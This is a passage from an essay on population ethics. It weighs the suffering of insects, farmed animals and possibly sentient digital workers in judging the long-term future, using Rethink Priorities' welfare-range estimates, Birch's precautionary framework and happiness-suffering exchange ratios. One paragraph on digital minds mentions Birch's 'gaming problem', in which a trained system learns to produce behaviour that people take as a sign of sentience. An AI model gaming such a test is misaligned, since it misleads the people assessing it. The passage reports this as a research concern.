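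Sebo thinks utilitarians should accept Pascal's bugging in theory. It seems absurd, but he expects human bias and ignorance to make it seem so even if it is correct. In practice, he thinks utilitarians can often avoid it, because we know very little about how to help microbes and because keeping humanity alive may do more for other beings in the long run. He concedes that the first reason holds only if we have no knowledge or power at all. If we have a little, microbes still enter the calculation and may determine its result.

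These practical replies help someone choose what to do, but they don't help us judge a future. We can ask whether the control programs make a future bad even if we can't help them. A better reply is that we need evidence about whether their lives would be good or bad. That they would be slightly bad was only an assumption in the example. If slightly good lives were just as likely, the two possibilities would cancel out and the programs would add nothing to the expected total. People who care only about suffering can't use this reply, because for them the chance of good lives doesn't offset the chance of bad ones.

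Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong challenge Sebo's practical moderation. They report that in his later book *The Moral Circle*, he finds it plausible that he is permitted to neglect the microbes living in and on his own body, but they can't see what in his principles supports this. They don't say whether we should accept the radical conclusion or treat its absurdity as a reason to reject one of the principles behind it.

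### Thresholds and precautions

Another way to avoid Pascal's bugging is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. That excludes the control programs, but it makes the result depend on how we group the beings. Suppose the threshold is 2 percent and the civilisation uses a hundred unrelated designs of digital worker, each with an independent 1 percent chance of being sentient. We would ignore every design, even though the chance that at least one is sentient is about 63 percent.

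Birch proposes taking precautions in proportion to the risk. He begins with Kate Bainbridge, who at 26 had an illness that left her unresponsive for about five months. Clinicians presumed she was unconscious and didn't explain her treatment to her. Once she could communicate again, she described how frightening and painful it had been to have suction through her mouth. Birch argues that wrongly denying sentience tends to do more harm than wrongly attributing it.

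Birch therefore asks whether something is a "sentience candidate" rather than whether it is sentient. A candidate is a system for which the evidence shows a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore. The evidence must also be rich enough to identify what might harm the system and to design precautions. Birch thinks that adult insects and many crabs qualify, the crabs partly because hermit crabs will tolerate a stronger electric shock to keep a better shell. He classes spiders, insect larvae and nematodes as priorities for investigation. Citizens' panels would then decide which precautions were proportionate.

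Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong object that caution can support opposite policies. If we most want to avoid hurting fish, weak evidence of pain is enough to restrict fishing, but if we most want to avoid harming the people who catch and eat them, we should wait for strong evidence. Which mistake does more harm depends on how many beings are sentient and how much they feel, which is the question in dispute. In a 2026 commentary on Birch's book, Tomasz Zuradzki also asks him for a justification that accounts for the differences between domains.

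They also doubt that a panel of humans would consider insects' interests fairly. They estimate that if insects have a 10 percent chance of having a millionth of a human's sentience, a panel that allocated seats by probability, degree of sentience and population would have about a hundred insect representatives for every human one. John Adenitire similarly worries that Birch's search for common ground between very different ethical views could leave animals with only minimal protection.

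Caution is just as ambiguous in the example future. A civilisation that most wants to avoid hurting digital workers might decide not to create them, but one that most wants to avoid losing 10^20 flourishing lives might create them anyway. Birch's framework can justify safeguards even if the probability of sentience is far below 0.1. But it doesn't weigh the workers' welfare against the people's, so it can't replace multiplication for judging whether the future is good overall.

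### Whether digital minds could suffer

Anyone who judges the future in the worked example by multiplication must decide whether the digital workers' probability of sentience is above 0.1. The answer may differ between a simulated brain and an AI system trained to do a job. Birch points out that an emulation of an animal's brain could be sentient without being especially intelligent, so intelligence is a poor guide to sentience.

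Much of the dispute depends on whether performing the right computations is enough to produce a mind, a view called computational functionalism. If it is, a sufficiently faithful simulation of a mouse's brain could feel pain as the mouse does. But if feeling requires a living body, the simulation might predict everything the mouse would do without feeling anything.

Behaviour is especially weak evidence of sentience in trained systems. Once people treat certain behaviour as a sign of sentience, a system or its designer may learn to produce it, which Birch calls the gaming problem. A company that owned digital workers would have the opposite incentive, to train them never to complain. Birch would look instead for "deep computational markers", features that functionalist theories associate with consciousness. In one of these theories, global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when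 the brain broadcasts it to many specialised systems at once. If an AI system had learned to recreate such a workspace without anyone deliberately building it, Birch would count the system as a sentience candidate.

Birch's *Précis of The Edge of Sentience* (2025) has drawn twenty-one replies in the journal *Animal Sentience*, several of them about AI. Lori Marino's has the bluntest title, "AI is not the kind of thing that can ever be sentient". Tim Crane's title refers only to "real existing AI", which is narrower, since someone could dismiss today's systems and still take brain emulations seriously. Mads Hansen and Christoffer Olesen discuss self-maintenance, the work an organism does to keep itself going, which a program on a server does little of.

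Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong raise a different doubt, about whether making trade-offs is evidence of feeling. A chess program can give up a bishop for control of the board, presumably without feeling anything. The same doubt applies to Birch's evidence about animals, such as a hermit crab that may weigh avoiding a shock against keeping its shell.

Even someone fairly sceptical about digital consciousness can calculate a negative expected total for the worked future. Suppose she gives computational functionalism a 30 percent chance of being true and thinks that, if it is, there is a 50 percent chance that the digital workers perform the right computations. She is then 85 percent confident that they feel nothing, but her expected total is still −5 × 10^19. It would be positive only if she were more than 90 percent confident. Marino's claim, taken literally, would justify that confidence,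 but it would also mean that no possible brain emulation could feel anything. That seems too strong, given how little agreement there is about consciousness.

Sentience would not by itself make the workers' lives bad. If they were sentient and enjoyed their work, they would improve the future.

### The shifting baseline of the size test

Under the size test, counting insects raises both the threshold and the future total. The following estimate of how far the threshold rises is an inference from rough figures, not an established result.

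Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong put the number of insects alive today at about 10^19. If the number has been similar for 300 million years and each insect lived for a year, about 3 × 10^27 insects have lived on Earth. That is about 30,000 times the 10^23 small wild animals in the worked future. If each past insect suffered about as much as each of these animals would, the animals would add very little to the suffering that has already happened.

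A future with 10^17 people in agony would not necessarily contain vastly more suffering than the past. If every past insect spent one hour of its life in terror, the total is about 3.4 × 10^23 years, compared with 8 × 10^18 years of human agony. The amounts of suffering would be equal if an hour of insect terror counted for about a forty-thousandth as much as an hour of human agony. The future would contain vastly more suffering only if insect terror counted for far less than that.

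The size test compares a future's suffering with Earth's past suffering. By this test, the person who gave every being equal weight should deny that the future in the worked example is an s-risk, even though they reached the bleakest total for it. The person who counted only humans and thought that future very good should call it one. To exceed Earth's past suffering a thousandfold through insects alone, a civilisation would need about a thousand planets with as many insects as Earth, for another 300 million years.

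DiGiovanni suggests factory farming plausibly caused a large fraction of all the suffering in Earth's history. That could be true only if insects count for almost nothing. To match the total suffering of insects, each of the 3.5 trillion farmed animals in the earlier estimate would have to suffer nearly a quadrillion times as much as an average insect.

The usual definitions of an s-risk don't specify how to handle uncertainty about whether insects can suffer. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 percent chance that they can, and leaves past fish and other wild animals aside. She might say there is a 90 percent chance that the future in the worked example is an s-risk, because the past total is small if insects feel nothing. Or she might multiply the insects' past suffering by 0.1. If she otherwise gives all beings equal weight, the past total is still thousands of times larger than the future's,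 and she should conclude that the future isn't an s-risk.

The significance test avoids this problem, since nobody can help an insect that died 300 million years ago. But counting insects can still change the test's result, because it can greatly increase the expected future suffering we compare an event against.

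## How much each being's suffering weighs

Suppose someone gives a hen's pain a tenth of the weight she would give a human's in the same situation. She might think there is a one in ten chance that hens feel anything. She might be certain that they do, but think their pain is a tenth as intense. Or she might think their pain is just as intense but matters a tenth as much, because hens have a lower moral status. The expected total is the same in each case, so the reasons are easy to confuse. Research on hens could change her mind about whether they feel pain, or how strongly, but no experiment could show that an equally intense pain matters less in a hen.

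A being's welfare range is the distance between the best and the worst state it can be in. Unitarianism is the view that equal amounts of welfare count equally, no matter whose they are, and hierarchicalism is the denial of that view. Under unitarianism, a sentient being's moral weight depends only on how much welfare it is capable of.

The worked future contains 10^23 small wild animals at −0.1 each, which we can read as a tenth of the way from neutral to the worst life such an animal could have. If each has moral weight *w*, together they add −*w* × 10^22. Counting only these animals and the 10^20 flourishing people, the total is negative if *w* exceeds 0.01, meaning that a small animal's life counts for more than a hundredth of a human's.

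### Estimating welfare ranges

The most detailed attempt to estimate how much each being's suffering weighs is *Welfare Range Estimates* by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises charities and funders. The project behind it ran from May 2021 to February 2023 and later became a book, *Weighing Animal Welfare*, edited by the philosopher Bob Fischer. *Welfare Range Estimates* assumes unitarianism (equal amounts of welfare count equally, whoever has them) and hedonism (welfare consists only of pleasure and pain), so an animal's welfare range depends on how intense its pleasures and pains can be.

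Nobody can measure that intensity directly, so the researchers began with theories about what pleasure and pain are for. Feelings might mark some information as urgent, let an animal compare different options on a common scale, or help it learn. On any of these theories, the intensity of an animal's feelings could be linked to how complex its concepts and decisions are, or how rich its emotions are. The researchers listed more than 90 traits that might indicate such complexity, such as parental care and reversal learning (the ability to drop a response that no longer brings a reward). For each of 11 farmed species, they searched the scientific literature for every trait and judged it probably present, probably absent, or unknown. They then entered these judgments into several models and ran simulations that drew repeatedly from the uncertain inputs.

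The team adjusted its estimates for possible differences in the rate of experience and for the probability that each species is sentient. Some animals can see a light flicker at speeds where humans see a steady glow, which might mean that they experience more in each second. Jason Schukraft, who had studied this for the project, put the chance that species differ in their rate of experience in a morally relevant way at about 70 percent, and the chance that flicker thresholds roughly track that rate at about 40 percent, so the team applied only a discounted correction. The published figures are already multiplied by the probability of sentience, so multiplying by it again would count the same uncertainty twice.

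In the table below, a human's welfare range is 1. The last column applies each median to the animals in the worked future and adds the flourishing people, assuming that animals and people live equally long.

| Species | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile | Total for the worked future (× 10^20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.005 | 0.515 | 1.031 | −50.5 |
| Chickens | 0.002 | 0.332 | 0.869 | −32.2 |
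| Octopuses | 0.004 | 0.213 | 1.471 | −20.3 |
| Carp | 0 | 0.089 | 0.568 | −7.9 |
| Bees | 0 | 0.071 | 0.461 | −6.1 |
| Salmon | 0 | 0.056 | 0.513 | −4.6 |
| Crayfish | 0 | 0.038 | 0.491 | −2.8 |
| Shrimp | 0 | 0.031 | 1.149 | −2.1 |
| Crabs | 0 | 0.023 | 0.414 | −1.3 |
| Black soldier flies | 0 | 0.013 | 0.196 | −0.3 |
| Silkworms | 0 | 0.002 | 0.073 | +0.8 |

If we use the median estimates, the future is good only if its animals resemble silkworms. But for all eleven species, the 5th percentile is below 0.01 and the 95th is above it, so the estimates are consistent with either a good or a bad future whichever species we pick.

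Lifespan matters too. The estimates compare how intensely animals can feel at a given moment, and Rethink Priorities warns against reading them as the value of a whole life. An animal with a welfare range of 0.5 that lives for 10 years has a sixteenth of the capacity for welfare of a human who lives for 80. The worked future counts lives without adjusting for their length. If its animals live for one year and its people for 80, the animals' welfare range would have to exceed 0.8 for their suffering to outweigh the people's happiness, and no median in the table is that high. If the animals had the welfare range of bees, their suffering would offset less than a tenth of that happiness.

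### Doubts about the estimates

Browning (2023), in *Welfare comparisons within and across species*, identifies a problem with comparing suffering across species. Suppose a frightening event doubles the level of a stress hormone in pigs but raises it by only 50% in hens. The pigs may be more frightened, or their hormones may respond more strongly to the same amount of fear. The measurements fit both explanations, and we can choose between them only by assuming that the two species are alike in some respect.

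Some of the traits, such as complex concepts and decisions, also look like better evidence of the variety of a being's feelings than of their intensity. Rethink Priorities accepts that humans seem to have a much greater variety of feelings than other animals, and that for a hedonist only intensity is likely to matter. A simpler mind might even suffer more, since a dog at the vet can't tell itself that the pain will soon be over. Rethink Priorities replies that each trait is relevant on some version of hedonism or some theory of pleasure and pain, and that it would need an independent check on the results before discarding any. No such check exists, which is a fair reason to keep the doubtful traits but also means that nobody can test whether the method works.

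Scoring traits as present or absent is also crude. Human parental care differs from a chicken's, but the team saw no way to quantify the difference without biasing the result towards humans. *A theoretical approach to improving interspecies welfare comparisons* offers one remedy, in which a panel of experts weights each trait by how much it reveals about welfare. That would make the judgements explicit, though the experts would face Browning's problem too.

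Gaps in the evidence could bias the estimates in either direction. Rethink Priorities found that studies rarely show an animal to lack a trait, and that some of the largest gaps concern emotional traits and invertebrates. It lowered an animal's score where evidence was missing, which could make scores too low. But if scientists seldom look for traits they don't expect to find, the existing evidence is too favourable to animals. Rethink Priorities thinks this might justify a discount of 25 to 50 percent, but not 90 percent. Halving the medians would leave shrimp and crabs just above 0.01 and put black soldier flies below it.

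The choice of model can make a larger difference. A comment on the forum post *Yes, shrimp matter* reports a welfare range of 0.43 for shrimp from the project's "quantitative model", which uses physiological measurements related to pain. The published median is about fourteen times lower, although some of that gap presumably comes from the adjustment for sentience. The team left the quantitative model out of its final estimates because too much data was missing.

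Giving up hedonism would matter less, according to Rethink Priorities' *Theories of Welfare and Welfare Range Estimates*, because pleasure and pain are a large part of welfare on most theories. A different theory would probably change the gap between humans and animals by less than a factor of ten. That is a modest change for a charity choosing between large effects, but it could easily change whether the worked future counts as dominated by suffering.

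In *New Open Access Book*, Fischer defends the looser conclusion that many farmed animals can probably feel pain not much less intense than the worst human pain. In the discussion under *Is RP's Moral Weights Project too animal friendly?*, he replied that critics would need a reason to think that another research team would find chickens' pain much weaker, or that neuron counts are a good guide to intensity. That is reasonable for chickens, but the evidence for small invertebrates is much thinner. Rethink Priorities is 65 percent confident, assuming hedonism and sentience, that the vertebrates in its study have welfare ranges within a factor of ten of a human's, and 60 percent confident that the invertebrates are within a factor of a hundred of those vertebrates. Even if both claims are true, an insect's welfare range could be as low as a thousandth of a human's.

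### Neuron counts and lower status

Many people who find these weights too high would rather use neuron counts. Shriver's *What Neuron Counts Can and Can't Tell Us about Moral Weight* lists some advantages: scientists can in principle measure them, they correlate to some extent with relevant mental abilities, and using them is better than ignoring animals altogether.

Neuron counts also give much lower weights. A human has about 86 billion neurons and a honeybee about a million, so a bee would have a weight of roughly 1/86,000, about 6,000 times lower than the median in the table. If the animals in the worked example had bees' brains, all 10^23 of them together would subtract about as much as the 10^17 people in agony, and the future would be very good. To reach a weight of 0.01, each animal would need about 860 million neurons.

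But many neurons have little to do with welfare. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, point out that much of the human cortex processes detailed visual information, yet blind people appear as aware as anyone else. Rethink Priorities' *Why Neuron Counts Shouldn’t Be Used as Proxies for Moral Weight* finds no straightforward evidence that neuron counts reliably predict the capacities that matter for welfare, and recommends using the counts only as one part of a combined score.

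Combining the methods tends to favour the higher estimate. Someone who is 80 percent confident in neuron counts, and gives the remaining 20 percent to the median for bees, gets an average weight of about 0.014. This is still above the threshold, so a sceptic has to be nearly certain that neuron counts are right to call the future good.

Hierarchicalism is another way to lower the animals' weight. As Shulman and Bostrom describe his view, the philosopher Shelly Kagan thinks that a being's interest in avoiding a certain amount of suffering should count in proportion to the being's status, which depends on its psychological attributes and potential. If a bee's status were a tenth of a human's, its weight would fall from 0.071 to 0.0071 and the flourishing people would outweigh the animals.

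Rethink Priorities considers hierarchicalism very hard to defend. It risks penalising animals twice, since the mental abilities that would give humans a higher moral status are often the same ones that supposedly give them a wider welfare range. Also, if status rises with psychological capacities, a headache would matter more in a mind with greater capacities than ours than an equally painful one in a human. Some philosophers reply that humans already have "full" moral status, which nothing can exceed, but they then have to explain why the scale stops there.

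### Whether wild animals' lives are bad

Giving the animals more moral weight makes the future in the worked example worse only because their lives are slightly bad. If their lives were slightly good, the extra weight would make that future better.

In 1995 the economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued that wild animals suffer more than they enjoy. Most species produce far more young than can survive, and he presumed that animals that die before they can mate have bad lives on balance. He supported his conclusion with an evolutionary model. *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?* (Groff and Ng 2019, *Biology & Philosophy*) found an error in the model, which means that it doesn't support his conclusion.

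In the model, an animal that reproduces feels an amount of enjoyment *E*, one that fails feels an amount of suffering *S*, and *n* animals fail for every one that succeeds. Strong feelings motivate animals but use up biological resources. Natural selection therefore favours the largest gap between the rewards of success and the penalties of failure that limited resources allow. Ng assumed that enjoyment and suffering are the same concave function of the resources used, so both take equal resources to produce, and each extra unit adds less feeling than the one before.

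Since suffering has to occur in *n* animals for each one that succeeds, it is *n* times as expensive to make failure hurt more as it is to make success more pleasant. If *C*_E is the cost of one animal's enjoyment and *C*_S the cost of one animal's suffering, the best use of the budget satisfies

*n* × *E*′(*C*_E) = *S*′(*C*_S),

where the primes stand for the extra feeling that a little more cost would produce. More failures mean more animals that suffer, but also less suffering for each. Ng thought that the numbers would always win, so that total suffering, *nS*, would exceed total enjoyment, *E*.

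Groff and Ng give a counterexample in which feeling increases with the three-quarters power of cost. In that case *E* = *n*³*S*. The table shows how the result changes with the power when ten animals fail for each one that succeeds.

| Feeling as a function of cost | Enjoyment per success, relative to suffering per failure | Overall balance |
|---|---|---|
| *C*^(1/4) | 2.2 times | Suffering is 4.6 times as great |
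| *C*^(1/2) | 10 times | Equal |
| *C*^(3/4) | 1,000 times | Enjoyment is 100 times as great |

All three functions are concave, so concavity alone doesn't guarantee that suffering exceeds enjoyment. Groff and Ng show that suffering must exceed enjoyment if the *square* of the function is also concave, which is true only of the first. They found no obvious biological evidence about whether the real function meets this condition.

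Groff and Ng also tried a logarithmic function, partly because perception often works that way. People find the difference between lines of 10 and 11 centimetres about as noticeable as the difference between 100 and 110. With this function, when nearly all the young fail, enjoyment exceeds suffering if the budget for feelings is small, and the reverse is true if it is large. If a larger budget means more intense experiences, the animals with the most intense feelings would be the most likely to suffer on balance, although Groff and Ng are unsure how to interpret the budget.

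The corrected model doesn't show that nature is good. In *How Much Do Wild Animals Suffer?* (2019), a blog post about the paper, Groff warns that both versions are probably deeply flawed, partly because ecosystems change and evolution depends on its own history. According to the paper, the model would also be less informative if emotions evolved mainly to regulate mood or focus attention rather than to reward success. The model also leaves out whatever an animal feels before it succeeds or fails, such as the contentment a young fish might feel while feeding for a month before a minute of terror.

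Ng's simpler argument from the number of early deaths doesn't need the model, but it depends on whether the young can feel anything before they die. Many insects die as eggs or larvae, and Birch classes insect larvae only as a priority for investigation. We also know less about the good side of animals' lives than the bad. Rethink Priorities quotes a review that found that animal welfare science is biased towards studying negative experiences.

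The animals can still determine the verdict when we are unsure whether their lives are good or bad. If they have a moral weight of 0.071 and their welfare is either −0.1 or +0.1, the expected total is negative for anyone more than about 57 percent confident that their lives are bad. At the weight of 0.013 for black soldier flies, the required confidence rises to about 88 percent. Ng's original argument might have justified that much confidence, but the corrected version doesn't.

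### Farmed chickens

Humans eat about 69 billion chickens each year, according to Reason's *Counting Neurons and the Moral Standing of People vs. Animals*. If each chicken lives for six weeks, that comes to about 8 billion years of chicken life annually, roughly as many years as all living humans together experience.

Rethink Priorities illustrates its method with a laying hen that spends the year about halfway between neutral and the worst state she can be in. In a cage-free system, she is only a quarter of the way from neutral to that worst state. If hens have a tenth of a human's welfare range, and both ranges extend equally far above and below neutral, moving her to a cage-free system for a year is worth 2.5 percent of the difference between a neutral year and a healthy one for a human. This is 0.025 disability-adjusted life-years, the unit health economists use to count lost years of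 healthy life.

The result depends on where zero lies as well as on the width of the range. Suppose human welfare can run from −50 to +50 and hen welfare from −5 to +5. If a hen's range were instead −9 to +1, it would still be a tenth as wide as a human's, but the same improvement would be worth 0.045 life-years, nearly twice as much. We therefore can't work out how bad a hen's life is from its welfare range alone.

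For illustration, we can assume that meat chickens are also halfway down their range and that people are on average halfway up theirs. At the median weight of 0.332, the chickens' misery then cancels about a third of humanity's happiness. At the 5th percentile it cancels almost none, and at the 95th it cancels 87 percent. On these assumptions, chickens alone would not make the present world bad. Reason also mentions 100 billion farmed fish. If that many are alive at once, have the median weight for carp and live as badly as the chickens, they would cancel all of humanity's happiness by themselves.

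"Halfway down" is only an assumption here, and few animal welfare scientists try to score lives on such a scale. The economists Bailey Norwood and Jayson Lusk scored farm animals' lives this way in their book *Compassion, by the Pound*, and at least one researcher who compares welfare across species suspects that their scores are too high. The group Welfare Footprint avoids a single score by estimating how many hours animals spend in pain of different intensities. It leaves users to decide when pain amounts to suffering, and according to its *Frequently asked questions*, comparing species is an optional extra step. The hours alone are enough to show that one housing system is better than another for hens, but deciding whether chickens make the world bad on the whole requires comparing them with humans.

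### The rebugnant conclusion

Fish could together outweigh chickens in that example, even though each fish counts for less, because there are so many of them. Sebo applies the same reasoning to ants and reaches what he calls the "rebugnant conclusion". If enough ants each have slightly positive welfare, a classical utilitarian must prefer creating them to creating a smaller population of very happy humans, other things being equal. The name is a play on Parfit's "repugnant conclusion" that a huge population of people with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one of people with excellent lives.

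A commenter under *What is a welfare range?* used Rethink Priorities' median estimates to calculate that a given amount of food energy seems to produce much more welfare in bees than in humans, if both are equally far up their welfare ranges. The commenter advised against populating the universe with bees on this basis yet.

Sebo would rather accept the conclusion than give up the parts of utilitarianism that lead to it. People who reject it can deny that an ant's welfare is comparable with a human's, that a greater total is always better, or that we must bring about the best outcome. Sebo doubts that the conclusion requires us to breed insects soon, for much the same practical reasons he gives about microbes, and because good lives would be especially hard to ensure while most young insects die early. But the question might arise without anyone intending it, because climate change could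 leave the world with more small animals and fewer large ones. For a utilitarian, whether that was an improvement could depend mainly on whether the small animals had good lives.

The reverse happens in the worked future, where the small animals are only slightly badly off but subtract more from the total than the 10^17 people in lifelong agony if each animal has a moral weight above 0.00001. Some people deny that any number of slightly bad lives can be worse than lives of agony. They object to adding up welfare across lives, so no estimate of a bee's welfare range would answer their objection.

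### Digital minds with more welfare than humans

Humans have the widest welfare range in Rethink Priorities' median estimates, but Shulman and Bostrom see no reason to expect that to remain true. They use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that gets far more welfare than a human from the same resources. Digital minds might need less energy than humans. If the energy that supports one human for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life. They might also run thousands of times faster than a brain, and so experience thousands of years in one calendar year.

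Shulman and Bostrom include rapid copying among the ways that digital minds could become super-beneficiaries. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that this confuses individuals with groups, since a million copies can have an enormous amount of welfare between them without any copy having more than a human. The worked future's table already gives the number of digital workers, so raising each worker's moral weight because workers are easy to copy would count their numbers twice. Speed, unlike copying, does increase the welfare each worker has at stake, since a fast worker could live a thousand subjective years in the time a person lives one.

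The size of the minds could matter as well. The same resources produce the most welfare in vast numbers of tiny minds if a mind's welfare grows more slowly with size than the resources needed to build it, and in a few giant minds if welfare grows faster. Shulman and Bostrom think it would be a suspicious coincidence if human-sized minds turned out to be the most efficient.

Shulman and Bostrom's most speculative suggestion is that digital minds could feel pleasures and pains more intense than any human can. They argue that evolution probably gave humans stronger pains than pleasures, because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, whereas no single meal or mating affects those chances nearly as much. Engineers could remove that imbalance by designing a mind whose pleasures were as intense as the worst torment. They might also create bliss or misery entirely outside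 human experience. Even if, as one could object, a feeling can't become more intense once it takes up all of someone's attention, Shulman and Bostrom reply that a larger mind might still contain a greater amount of it.

Researchers' methods for animals would help little in estimating these welfare ranges. Rethink Priorities expects animals' feelings to be comparable with ours partly because human abilities have precursors in other species, but a designed mind need not share that evolutionary history.

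A small number of extreme minds could then determine whether a whole civilisation's future counts as good or bad. In the worked example, each digital worker has a welfare of −0.1, and if the workers are sentient, they subtract ten times as much as the flourishing people add. If one worker in a thousand had a welfare of +100, those few would cancel the other workers' misery, and the future would be good again, leaving out the wild animals. If their welfare were −100 instead, they would double the workers' total misery.

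## How much happiness makes up for how much suffering

The idea that a few blissful digital workers can cancel out the misery of the rest assumes that one unit of happiness makes up for one unit of suffering. Many people reject that ratio. Some would want ten or a million units of happiness for each unit of suffering, and others think no amount would be enough.

### Two ratios

David Althaus describes these disagreements with two numbers. A person's N-ratio (N for "normative") is how many times more important they think it is to reduce bads than to increase comparable goods. Someone who thinks both are equally important has an N-ratio of 1. A person's E-ratio (E for "expected") is the ratio of goods to bads they expect in the future.

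Suppose someone expects the future to contain an amount *G* of goods and an amount *B* of bads. If each unit of bads counts *N* times as much as a unit of goods, the future's expected value is

*G* − *N* × *B*.

This is positive only if *G*/*B* is greater than *N*. Since *G*/*B* is the E-ratio, a future is good on balance only if the E-ratio exceeds the N-ratio.

If we count only the people in the worked future, there are 10^20 flourishing lives and 10^17 lives of agony, so the E-ratio is 1,000. For someone with an N-ratio of 100, the agony subtracts 10^19 and the total is 9 × 10^19, which makes the future very good. For someone with an N-ratio of 10,000, the agony subtracts 10^21 and the total is −9 × 10^20. If the digital workers are sentient and count as much as people, the E-ratio falls to about 0.1, and even someone with an N-ratio of 1 would judge the future to be bad.

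When several futures are possible, the E-ratio compares the total goods expected across all of them with the total bads expected. For example, there might be a 90 percent chance of a future with 1 unit of happiness and 2 of suffering, and a 10 percent chance of one with 1,000 units of happiness and 1 of suffering. The E-ratio would then be about 53, although the future would probably contain more suffering than happiness. In an essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Althaus and Gloor suspect that our own prospects are somewhat like this. They say that most of the happiness they expect comes from a few unlikely scenarios with vast amounts of it, so the median future is less likely to be positive.

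Both ratios also depend on what a person counts as good or bad. Althaus imagines a utilitarian with an E-ratio of 1,000 and an AI, built to maximise paperclips and minimise spam emails, with an E-ratio of 0.1. The two could agree on every fact about the future, including how much pleasure and how many paperclips it will contain.

### Finding someone's N-ratio

Althaus suggests estimating N-ratios with thought experiments. Suppose you could create a world in which *X* people live in a utopia without involuntary suffering, where everyone is extremely kind, intelligent and compassionate. The world would also contain 100 people in extreme suffering. What is the smallest *X* for which you would create it? Someone who answers 100,000 thinks it takes 1,000 utopian lives to make up for each life of extreme suffering. If a flourishing life in the future in the worked example is as good as a utopian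 one, this person would be almost exactly indifferent to that future.

The answers probably depend on the wording. People might give a smaller number if the question were about preserving such a world rather than creating it, or if the same people experienced both the happiness and the suffering.

Exchange rates between happiness and suffering also depend on the kind of suffering. Althaus imagines a woman, also called Anna, who would accept a minute of torture only in return for many years of flourishing, but would accept a week of depression for a single hour of it. If "many years" means ten, she wants more than five million minutes of flourishing for each minute of torture, but only one hour for every 168 hours of depression. The two rates differ by a factor of nearly a billion. Anna would think the future in the worked example terrible if the agony in it resembles torture. If it resembles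 depression, she would approve of that future even if depressed people outnumbered flourishing ones by a hundred to one.

Tomasik, in *Is my suffering focus a bias based on unfamiliarity with superhappiness?*, describes a similar pattern in his own judgements. He might say that mild pleasure for about a hundred people can outweigh mild pain for one. He thinks outweighing a minute of burning alive would take something like billions of years of happiness, if any amount could be enough. A single N-ratio can't represent his view or Anna's, so Althaus suggests separate ratios for different kinds of suffering and happiness.

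Another method is to look at the trades people would make in their own lives. An anonymous friend of Tomasik's recommends it in *Utilitarian Exchange Rates* (2014) because there may be no deep difference between our own future experiences and other people's. But it is hard to keep other values out of such trades. If you ask how much extra healthy life would make up for a minute of burning alive, you may be swayed by the good you could do in that time. The friend suggests imagining a machine that produces only the raw feelings. The suffering may then seem just as bad and the happiness much less good, either because we had been valuing something other than happiness or because we can't imagine how good the machine would feel.

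Trades within a life also leave out whether the person who suffers is the one who gets the happiness, which many people care about. Tomasik finds it less wrong to accept suffering for one's own happiness than to impose it on someone else. In the worked future, the people in agony get none of the happiness that is supposed to make up for their agony.

### Guesses about the far future

Guesses about the E-ratio vary widely. Tomasik finds it plausible that space colonisation would produce about 10 times as much happiness as suffering, or maybe 100 times. This doesn't conflict with his 70 percent estimate, which covered only suffering. Althaus and Gloor report that some prominent members of the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good, have privately put the ratio at 1,000,000 to 1. Althaus and Gloor think this is far too high, though they accept that the ratio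 is greater than one, plausibly by quite a bit.

These figures are opinions, and no measurement supports one over another. Many people would still reach opposite conclusions depending on which figure they used. Someone with an N-ratio of 1,000 would call the future bad if they accepted Tomasik's guess and very good if they accepted the guess of a million to one.

Althaus and Gloor object to the higher figure mainly because our understanding of the future could be wrong in ways we haven't thought of. Suppose, for simplicity, that the future will be either entirely happy or entirely miserable, and equally large either way. An E-ratio of a million would then require the chance of the miserable future to be about one in a million, and it is hard to see how anyone could be that confident. An optimist could reply that miserable futures would probably be much smaller, because few agents would set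 out to create misery while many might set out to create happiness. If the miserable future contained only a thousandth as much suffering as the happy one contained happiness, a one in a thousand chance of it would give the same E-ratio. But the optimist would then have to be confident about the size of the worst futures, which is also hard to justify.

Even a modest N-ratio may imply that the present world contains more bad than good. Tomasik thinks that anyone with an N-ratio of 10 would conclude this about human life overall, and he cites an argument by Bruno Contestabile that a ratio of 1.5 or 3 would be enough.

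### One view on different scales

The N-ratio seems to describe a person's values, and the E-ratio their beliefs about the future. That distinction works only if there is a fact about how much happiness equals how much suffering. Knutsson (2016), in *What Is the Difference Between Weak Negative and Non-Negative Ethical Views?*, doubts that there is such a fact.

Suppose someone says that a depressed person about to commit suicide is as badly off as a researcher is well off when she makes a discovery she has worked towards all her life. Someone else replies that matching such despair would take far more happiness, such as a heroin rush, or perhaps more happiness than any human has ever felt. Both might say that they give equal weight to equal amounts of happiness and suffering, but they disagree about which amounts are equal. Knutsson thinks this disagreement is at least partly about values.

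The worked future shows how much can depend on the choice of scale. In the table below, three people give a flourishing life the same score of +1 but score a life of agony differently.

| Score for a life of agony | N-ratio | E-ratio | Total for the people |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 10,000 | 1,000 | −9 × 10^20 |
| −100 | 100 | 10 | −9 × 10^20 |
| −10,000 | 1 | 0.1 | −9 × 10^20 |

The first and third people agree about who will exist and what will happen to them, and they would make the same choice between any two populations made up of these two kinds of lives. This is true even though the first sounds like an optimist with strongly suffering-focused values and the third sounds like a classical utilitarian with a bleak forecast. Multiplying the score for agony by some number divides both ratios by that number, so it never changes which ratio is larger.

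The rule that the E-ratio must exceed the N-ratio therefore still holds when the scale changes, but neither ratio means much by itself. If Tomasik expects a hundred times as much happiness as suffering and someone else expects a million times as much, part of the difference may come from how they score agony. Althaus's question about the utopia avoids this problem because people can answer it by saying how many lives of one kind would make up for lives of another, without scoring either.

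### Looking for a common unit

If happiness and suffering came in natural units, at most one of the scores in the table would be right. *Measuring Happiness and Suffering* (Knutsson 2016) illustrates what such units would have to make possible. Suppose Ann is suffering, and Ben, Chloe and Diana are each happy to half the degree that Ann suffers. To say that there is more happiness than suffering among them, we must be able to calculate −2 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 1. This requires a single scale with a zero point, on which we can say that one person's suffering is twice another's happiness and add the two, as we can add lengths. The measurements could be approximate, but most economists, and many psychologists who study happiness, doubt that such a scale exists.

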